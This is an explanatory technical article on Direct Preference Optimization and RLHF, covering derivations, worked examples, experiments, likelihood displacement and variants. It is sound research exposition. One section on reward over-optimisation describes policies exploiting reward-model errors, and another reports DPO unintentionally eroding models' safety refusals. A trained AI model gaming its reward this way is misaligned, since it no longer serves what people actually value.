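Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The exponentials are e² = 7.389 for A and e⁰ = 1 for B. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 3.695 and 0.5, which add up to Z = 4.195. Dividing by Z gives the best policy: 0.881 for A and 0.119 for B.

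This policy has an average reward of 0.881 and a drift penalty of 0.164, which gives a score of 0.717. A policy that always chose A would have the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.347, for a score of 0.653. The unchanged reference policy would score 0.5.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

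In the example, the first term is 0.283 for A and −0.717 for B. The second term is 0.717 for both, and adding it recovers the original rewards of 1 and 0. Someone who didn't know Z would get both rewards wrong by the same amount, but would still find that they differ by exactly 1.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so they share the same β · log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

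P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β · log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other one. The sum Z(x), which was impossible to compute, is gone, and every remaining quantity is a probability that a language model can compute. Z(x) would have stayed in the equation if people had scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them.

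The same two answers show the effect of β.

| β | Best policy's probability of A | Probability of B | β · log ratio for A | β · log ratio for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.380 | −0.620 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.283 | −0.717 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.069 | −0.931 | 1 |

A reward gap of 1 means that labellers choose A 73% of the time, whatever β is. With β at 1, the best policy also gives A 73% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the policy give A almost every time, although more than a quarter of labellers preferred B.

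The odds of A against B grow by the same factor, e^(gap/β), whatever the starting probabilities, and this factor is 7.4 when β is 0.5. If the reference policy gave A a probability of only 0.01, the best policy would raise it to 0.07 and still usually answer B. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regard the two methods as conditionally equivalent because the best policy depends on the reference policy in this way.

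### The loss and the implicit reward

To get a training loss, Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π* and made the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible:

L(θ) = − E[ log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

This is the loss that trains an ordinary reward model, with one substitution. Where the reward model's score used to be, there is now

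r̂(x, y) = β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

This quantity, the implicit reward, is positive for an answer that has become more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative for one that has become less probable. Lambert notes that people often misunderstand DPO on this point: it still learns a reward model, but the scores come from the language model's own probabilities. The language model is already the optimal policy for those scores, so no reinforcement learning step is needed.

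For each pair, the program needs the log-probabilities of both answers under both models. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −55, and the policy in training gives both −58. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. Their difference, called the margin, is 0.5. The predicted chance that a labeller chooses the preferred answer is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. The preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, although the policy in training gives both answers the same probability, because the reward measures how far each answer's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference policy.

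Like the drift penalty in RLHF, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Each token contributes β times the log ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference models, so every token gets a score even though people judged only whole answers.

Other researchers were also looking for ways to avoid reinforcement learning. Lambert counts SLiC-HF as the first modern method of this kind. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that SLiC-HF pushes the preferred answer's log-probability above the other's by a fixed margin and adds an ordinary supervised loss on good answers. The SLiC-HF loss has no reference policy and was not derived from the RLHF objective.

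### What each update does

The gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L = − β · E[ σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ]

(The derivation in the paper's appendix swaps the two answers inside σ by mistake. The version in its main text, given here, is right.)

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign. The term ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) then pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, and −∇log π_θ(y_l|x) pushes down the probability of the rejected one. Both terms change the same weights, so an update can lower both probabilities as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

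The factor σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals one minus the probability that the implicit reward gives to the labeller's choice, just as in reward model training. At the start the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every margin is zero and, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, every pair has a weight of exactly 1/2. If the implicit reward ranks a pair wrongly by 2 points, the weight rises to 0.88. If it ranks the pair correctly by 2 points, the weight drops to 0.12, and at 4 points it is under 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly, while correctly ranked pairs have less influence as their margins grow.

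β affects how soon that happens. To reach a margin of 2 with β at 0.5, the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to shift by 4. With β at 0.1, it has to shift by 20. The loss contains no separate drift penalty, but a large β makes the updates fade while the policy is still close to the reference.

Disagreement between labellers also limits the margin. If many labellers judge the same pair and 73% choose A, the gradients from the opposing labels cancel when the margin reaches 1, the true reward gap. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so no opposing label within that pair limits the margin, and it can keep growing.

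Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, using a baseline called unlikelihood training that raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Asked to summarise a forum post, the resulting model wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" for many lines. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, training can keep improving its objective by making a rejected answer ever less probable, even as this damages the rest of the model's language. Removing the weight also removes the reference policy from the gradient, because the policy enters only through the weight.

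### The equivalence theorem

Probabilities must add up to one and rewards need not, so a log ratio cannot represent every reward function exactly. The paper's main theorem shows that, under mild assumptions, it can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term affects neither the preferences between responses to the same prompt nor the optimal policy.

The proof treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. They also have the same best policy, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which Z(x) then divides out.

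The theorem assumes that β is above zero and that the reference policy gives every answer a probability above zero. It then states that every class of equivalent rewards contains a function of the form

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

for some policy π. To prove this, take any reward in the class and subtract β · log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. By the inversion formula, the result is exactly β times the log ratio for that reward's best policy. A further argument shows that each class contains only one such function. If there were two, their policies would differ by a constant factor for each prompt, and since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the factor would have to be 1. In the two-answer example, that unique function gives A 0.283 and B −0.717.

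The assumption about the reference policy is easy to meet, because a language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability. But the theorem covers only which rewards the formula can represent. DPO training reaches the same policy as an ideal RLHF run only if people's choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data contain enough comparisons to determine the rewards, and training finds the minimum of the loss.

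The network must also be able to represent π*. The derivation searches over all possible distributions, but a real network has a fixed number of weights and can produce only some of them. DPO finds the right policy if the network can represent the true reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that when the network cannot do so, DPO finds the closest reward it can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. The result can then change with the mix of comparisons, even when the labels contain no errors.

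The theorem also doesn't settle how well an implicit reward judges answers unlike those in its training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the implicit reward fitted the training data about as well as a separate reward model but did worse on new data, especially of a different kind. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types from the same language models on the same pairs. They traced the gap to the implicit reward's heavier reliance on the particular tokens in an answer. Implicit rewards were less accurate than separate reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

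A model can be good at judging answers and still be unable to write them. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked the correct route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for a separate reward model. The same model never produced a correct route when asked to write one. An implicit reward can rank two answers correctly while both remain extremely improbable, because it measures only how their probabilities have changed.

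### The procedure in practice

Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which the developer samples two answers to each prompt from the reference policy, asks people which is better, and minimises the loss on the resulting pairs. They expected most users to skip the sampling and labelling and reuse published comparisons.

As in RLHF, training normally starts from the SFT model and uses it as the reference policy. Ideally, this model also generated the answers in the preference data. If the SFT model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning another model on the preferred answers alone. This brings the reference policy closer to the unknown model that produced the data.

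The original DPO paper used a default β of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose to one millionth over the first 150 steps. For summaries, it used a β of 0.5. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after people had worked out which data to use and found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first popular model trained with DPO. Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B followed.

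DPO needs two networks, while PPO can need four. The reference policy never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training and then unload the reference network. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use.

The source of the pairs has changed since 2023. According to Lambert, most popular datasets now contain answers from a range of models, and a leading model chooses the preferred one. Much of the preference data for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 pairs a preferred answer from Qwen 3 32B with a rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. The idea, called delta learning, is that the gap in quality within a pair matters more than how good either answer is.

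These pairs differ from those assumed in the original derivation. Neither answer comes from the reference policy, and the label depends only on which model wrote each answer, without any comparison of the two. The implicit reward then captures whatever separates a large model's answers from a small one's. Ettinger and colleagues found that strong contrast within pairs was critical to DPO's gains on Olmo 3, and that too much training made the model worse. Their unfiltered data also had a length bias, with preferred answers often longer than rejected ones.

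The same recipe doesn't work for every model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the Olmo 3 pairs to train a model that sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, or experts. The first DPO run finished normally but left the model less accurate than the SFT checkpoint, though the same recipe had caused no such loss in a conventional model. The team suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts, which they had set up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched these off, DPO improved the answers and preserved the model's reasoning.

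### Choosing β

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tests DPO at five values of β on about 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. The results below are for an SFT model based on Mistral 7B. The win rate is against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. The last two columns show how often the preferred answer in unseen pairs had the higher implicit reward, and how often it had the higher probability.

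| β | Win rate | Ranked correctly by implicit reward | Ranked correctly by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 76.6% | 70.4% |

At the usual β of 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but the model still gave the rejected answer a higher probability in about half of them. Reducing β narrowed the difference by letting the model move further from where it started. Both rankings were most accurate at 0.005, but the model's answers got worse. A second model, Tülu 2 7B, did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005.

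Liu and colleagues also tried stronger models as the reference policy in place of the SFT model. This helped only when the stronger model was similar to the one being trained, for instance in its architecture or pretraining data.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2 Large had to continue the first few tokens of a film review in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier scored the result. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs from each set, 150,000 in total. They then made 22 training runs with several methods, varying how strongly each run held the policy to its starting point. Every 100 steps they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

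DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain PPO's lower results. PPO must have been worse at optimising the objective, at least in these implementations. The task was simple, though, with short prompts and a single quality to improve.

The second test used Reddit posts and the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57% at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's results could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while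 DPO's declined much less. The team had barely tuned β. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve on the SFT model, so the rejected summaries evidently carried useful information.

To check GPT-4's judgement, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, compared summaries from the two methods. They preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the lead is probably real but could be small. Most pairs had two judges, who agreed with each other only 65% of the time.

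GPT-4's results for the same comparison depended on the prompt. When asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO 47% of the time, which would make PPO the winner. When the prompt also asked for concision, it chose DPO 54% of the time. The team used the second prompt for its main results because the win rates were closer to those from human judges, and because without the request for concision GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

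The researchers also tested the DPO and PPO summarisers on news articles, which neither was trained on. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. PPO scored lower even though it had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which DPO can't use.

For dialogue, the team used a dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in two possible replies, with the one a human preferred marked. No SFT model was available, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, another open model, on the preferred replies to make the reference policy. GPT-4 then compared each method's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset. DPO was the only method that improved on those replies without heavy computation when generating a response. It matched or beat sampling 128 replies to every prompt and returning the one a reward model scored highest.

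This experiment does not show that DPO beats PPO at dialogue, because the only PPO model the team tested was a public one, and they found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

GPT-4, the judge, also made mistakes. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about a made-up "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred reply, "11", as direct and accurate.

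The largest model in these experiments had 6 billion weights. Later releases showed that DPO also works on larger models, such as Nemotron 4, which has 340 billion. DPO's lead over PPO has not held up as well. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) identified the details PPO needs to perform well, and with those in place PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to programming. Lambert cites several other comparisons that favour reinforcement learning by a small margin, and adds that developers still use DPO widely because it is simple and because the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

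## Why the two methods give different models in practice

RLHF and DPO share an optimum under conditions that real preference data do not meet. Most datasets contain only a few answers per prompt, and the two methods treat answers outside the dataset differently. PPO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, so an answer that becomes more probable soon appears in a batch, where the reward model scores it and the drift penalty applies to it. Ordinary DPO is an offline method, meaning it trains on a fixed dataset and never samples. Researchers call the data on-policy if the model in training wrote the answers and off-policy if another model did.

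### What the pairs leave open

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C 0.2, and the dataset contains a single pair, in which a labeller preferred A to B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 therefore has the same loss as one with 0.06, 0.02 and 0.92, since A is three times as probable as B in both. The drift penalty in RLHF is much larger for the second policy, whose KL divergence from the reference is 1.23 nats, compared with 0.10 for the first.

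Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this. Any policy that PPO can find by optimising a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. Their counter-example needs a reference policy that gives one answer a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does. In a small experiment with 8 prompts, 8 answers and an incomplete set of comparisons, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the data. The separate reward model also overrated some missing answers, but the drift penalty kept PPO from moving much probability to them.

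How a developer builds the pairs also affects the result. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the chosen answers come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones, independently, from π_l, that policy is

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

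where ∝ means "proportional to". With β at 0.1, an answer that is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling. The log of the ratio π_w/π_l takes the place of the reward, whether or not it matches anything people value. A separate reward model fitted to the same pairs would learn the same ratio, so an RLHF run avoids this only if its comparisons come from somewhere else.

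A falling DPO loss does not guarantee better answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that no theorem links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward, although DPO avoids the noise of estimating a reward from single samples and can learn from answers written by any model.

### Likelihood displacement

At the start of DPO, both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer's log ratio is −2 and the rejected answer's is −8. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the loss has fallen to about 0.437. The model now fits the preference better, yet the chosen answer has only 14% of its original probability and the rejected answer has 0.03%. Since probabilities add to one, some answer outside the pair must have become more likely.

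In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss is also falling. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

The simplest experiments trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability went mainly to other spellings of "yes". Earlier explanations attributed such drops to long answers, large datasets or limited model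 capacity, none of which applies to a single token and a single prompt.

This happens because a model computes each token's probability from a raw score, which is the inner product of the token's output vector with the model's final hidden state. A DPO update moves the hidden state along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. As a simplified example, each vector could be a single number, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is −1 − (−2) = 1, so the update moves the hidden state towards "Yes". A step of that size raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

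For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨ H_w, H_l ⟩ − ‖ H_w ‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. The team sorted a public dataset, UltraFeedback, by this score and trained three models on separate subsets of 512 pairs. In all three models, the chosen answers' log-probability fell more after training on higher-scoring subsets and rose after training on the lowest-scoring one. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other had been suggested earlier as a predictor, but it did not predict the effect.

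A second explanation concerns the rejected answer. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down one answer mostly raises the probability of whatever was already most likely. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, a step of size 1 against the third raises the first token's raw score by 0.8 and the second's by only 0.15, so the new probabilities are about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The second token loses 40% of its probability although nothing pushed against it directly. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, weakened the effect by computing each update at slightly perturbed output-layer weights, which added almost no computation. On a summarisation dataset, this raised the probability of the chosen answers and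 slowed the fall in probability of the rejected ones.

Some decline in the probability of the chosen answers is normal. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers first, so those answers resemble samples from it. Averaged over samples from the reference policy, the log ratio log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative once the policy differs from the reference. In their experiments, win rates at first rose while the chosen answers became less probable, and win rates fell only later.

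### When displacement removes refusals

The most serious result in *Unintentional Unalignment* concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two answers from the model itself and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a small reward model chose between them. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of prompts.

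DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The pairs did not reward helpfulness, which could otherwise have lowered the refusal rate. Most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, as in the "No" over "Never" example but with longer answers. The data were also on-policy, at least at the start, so sampling answers from the model being trained does not prevent the problem by itself.

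The team tried three remedies:

- Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers stopped the drop in refusals.
- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates by more than the supervised loss did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again.
- Using answers from a varied set of models, with labels from human raters, avoided the displacement altogether.

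The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit without the score by discarding both kinds. However, these were small models trained only on refusals, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training.

### Over-optimising the reward

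RLHF characteristically fails when the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

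The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · ( a − b · log d )

where a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a were 1 and b were 0.5, the score would peak at 1.36 when the divergence was 7.4 nats, and would be back to zero at about 55 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b and the same a, so the early gains were alike but the decline set in later. For best-of-n sampling, which picks the proxy's favourite among n answers, the formula was d · (a − b·d). Gao and colleagues fitted it on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

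Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise of the same variance, the true reward still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy reward. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must be wrong more systematically about unusual answers.

Gao and colleagues also found that the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the drift penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. InstructGPT models had received higher human ratings with a small penalty than with none.

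Adding comparisons improves the model slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The divergence a developer allows should grow only with log M, because any more adds risk without gain. The rule fitted well with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, though the tests used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of answers, not PPO.

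DPO's results follow the same curve, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues used three direct methods and seven values of β to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models diverged further from the reference model, and Gao's formula fitted them well. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked after a quarter of the data, and the smallest model deteriorated almost at once.

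In direct methods, the trouble comes from answers that the preference pairs don't cover, the gap described earlier. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Developers also get little warning, because among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was related to the win rate. They have to test the model's actual answers to know when to stop.

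### Length bias

People and model judges often prefer longer answers, and both methods can turn a mild preference into a strong one. In RLHF, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. In DPO, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it depends directly on length. If training raises the average token's log ratio by 0.02, the summed log ratio rises by 2 for a 100-token answer and by 8 for a 400-token answer. With β at 0.1, the longer answer's implicit reward rises by 0.6 more than the shorter one's, even if the longer answer is no better.

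Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in implicit reward was explained by response length alone. Length explained more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when the constraint on divergence was tight. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one held close to the reference model, learns the simplest feature that distinguishes the two responses in each pair. Penalising length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation.

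Length also affects likelihood displacement. Hidden states for different answers nearly always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected answer increases the CHES score. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. A developer who adds many long rejected answers to correct length bias may therefore make the chosen answers less probable.

### PPO and DPO on the same data

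In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, PPO did best on every task, but this result depended on three details of the PPO runs: rescaling the advantages within a batch, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference policy toward the trained one. They also found that DPO's performance fell more when the answers in the dataset differed from what the model itself would write.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used both methods to train the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, on the same pairs from five datasets. The averages below cover eleven benchmarks, grouped into six skills.

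| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points ahead in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but 2.5 behind in truthfulness. PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may account for some of the gain. PPO's average safety lead of 2.3 points comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where volunteers vote on answers from anonymous models. DPO was slightly safer on three of the other four datasets.

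The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. Average scores for DPO models ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Training on a later set of Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers often preferred the more toxic answer. Preference training can therefore undo the safety gained in supervised training, even when the algorithm works as intended.

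### Fresh samples and better data

Researchers have recently studied which part of RLHF gives it the advantage and whether DPO can use it too. In iterative DPO, the developer samples new answers from the latest checkpoint, has a separate model label them, runs DPO on the new pairs and repeats. This usually beats a single offline run. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments and identified the separate labelling model as a key factor in this improvement, which could otherwise be attributed to the fresh samples alone. Zhang instead trains such a model first, then uses its estimated probabilities in place of hard labels on a fixed dataset. A pair that the model rates 60 to 40 then counts as a slight preference, which reduces the noise in training.

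Sampling still matters where the model must avoid errors that the dataset does not contain. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO on a narrow task with a strict output format. At low β, DPO broke the format on unfamiliar inputs. GRPO produced valid output every time, even with no drift penalty, because any malformed answer it sampled received an immediate reward of −1. The DPO pairs gave no such signal about answers outside the dataset.

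On-policy data is not automatically better, though. Pan and colleagues studied a simple form of online DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. They showed that this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for further work on offline methods, partly because some known weaknesses come from DPO's loss rather than from offline training in general.

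Researchers disagree about what makes a good pair. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers helped consistently, while varying the rejected ones with the chosen answers held fixed made little difference. They argue that a wide gap within a pair helps mainly because the chosen answer tends to be better. Ivison and colleagues, by contrast, found that accurate preferences mattered more than the quality of the answers, and the delta learning used for Olmo 3 relies on the gap itself. These findings are partly compatible. Two near-identical answers teach almost nothing, as both Pan's formula and the CHES results imply, but past some level of contrast a still worse rejected answer may add little, though these experiments don't show where that level is.

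### The reference policy as a design choice

The SFT checkpoint, which is the usual reference policy, often assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the chosen one. Suppose its log-probability for the rejected answer is 50 higher, which is plausible for long answers, and training reduces that gap to 20. The margin relative to the reference is then 30, so with β at 0.1, the weight on the pair's DPO update has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05. Training on that pair has nearly stopped, even though the model is still more likely to give the rejected answer.

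Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. A better reference policy only partly reduces the problem. Even a Llama-3-8B model that had already had preference training ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs wrongly. Their fix, HyPO, treats the reference policy as neutral on those pairs and leaves DPO unchanged on the rest. It achieved an average relative gain of 41% over DPO on chat benchmarks. The drawback is that the reference constrains the policy less on nearly half the data.

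Combining several reference policies has looked less promising. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a model of half a billion weights with seven references of up to 14 billion. Six of the seven references, each used alone in ordinary DPO, beat every mixture on one dataset and all but one mixture on the other. They conclude that a reference policy mainly keeps the language coherent, and that the preference pairs supply nearly all of the learning signal. However, they measured only how often the model ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one, and did not judge the answers it wrote.

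Many variants of DPO change the loss, the reference policy or both:

- IPO replaces the logistic loss with (m − 1)², where m is the margin between the implicit rewards. With β at 0.1, training aims for a gap of exactly 10 between the log ratios and pushes back if the gap grows larger. Rafailov and colleagues found it the least prone to over-optimisation of their three methods, but Razin and colleagues still observed likelihood displacement with it.
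- KTO needs no pairs. It learns from single answers marked good or bad, using a utility function from prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh gains and losses, as *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes.
- TR-DPO keeps the DPO loss but updates the reference policy during training.
- SimPO drops the reference policy and compares average log-probabilities per token, which also counters length bias. Its loss is −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ), where |y| is an answer's length in tokens and γ is a required gap.
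- ORPO also has no reference policy. It adds a term to the supervised loss that raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

These choices affect what researchers can learn by comparing weights later. A SimPO run still starts from an SFT checkpoint, so subtracting that checkpoint gives the change from preference training, even though no reference policy kept the model close to it. ORPO combines supervised and preference training in one stage, so a developer who applies it directly to a base model has no SFT checkpoint to subtract and can compute only the difference between the base and instruct models.

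## How safety behaviour is taught in released instruct models

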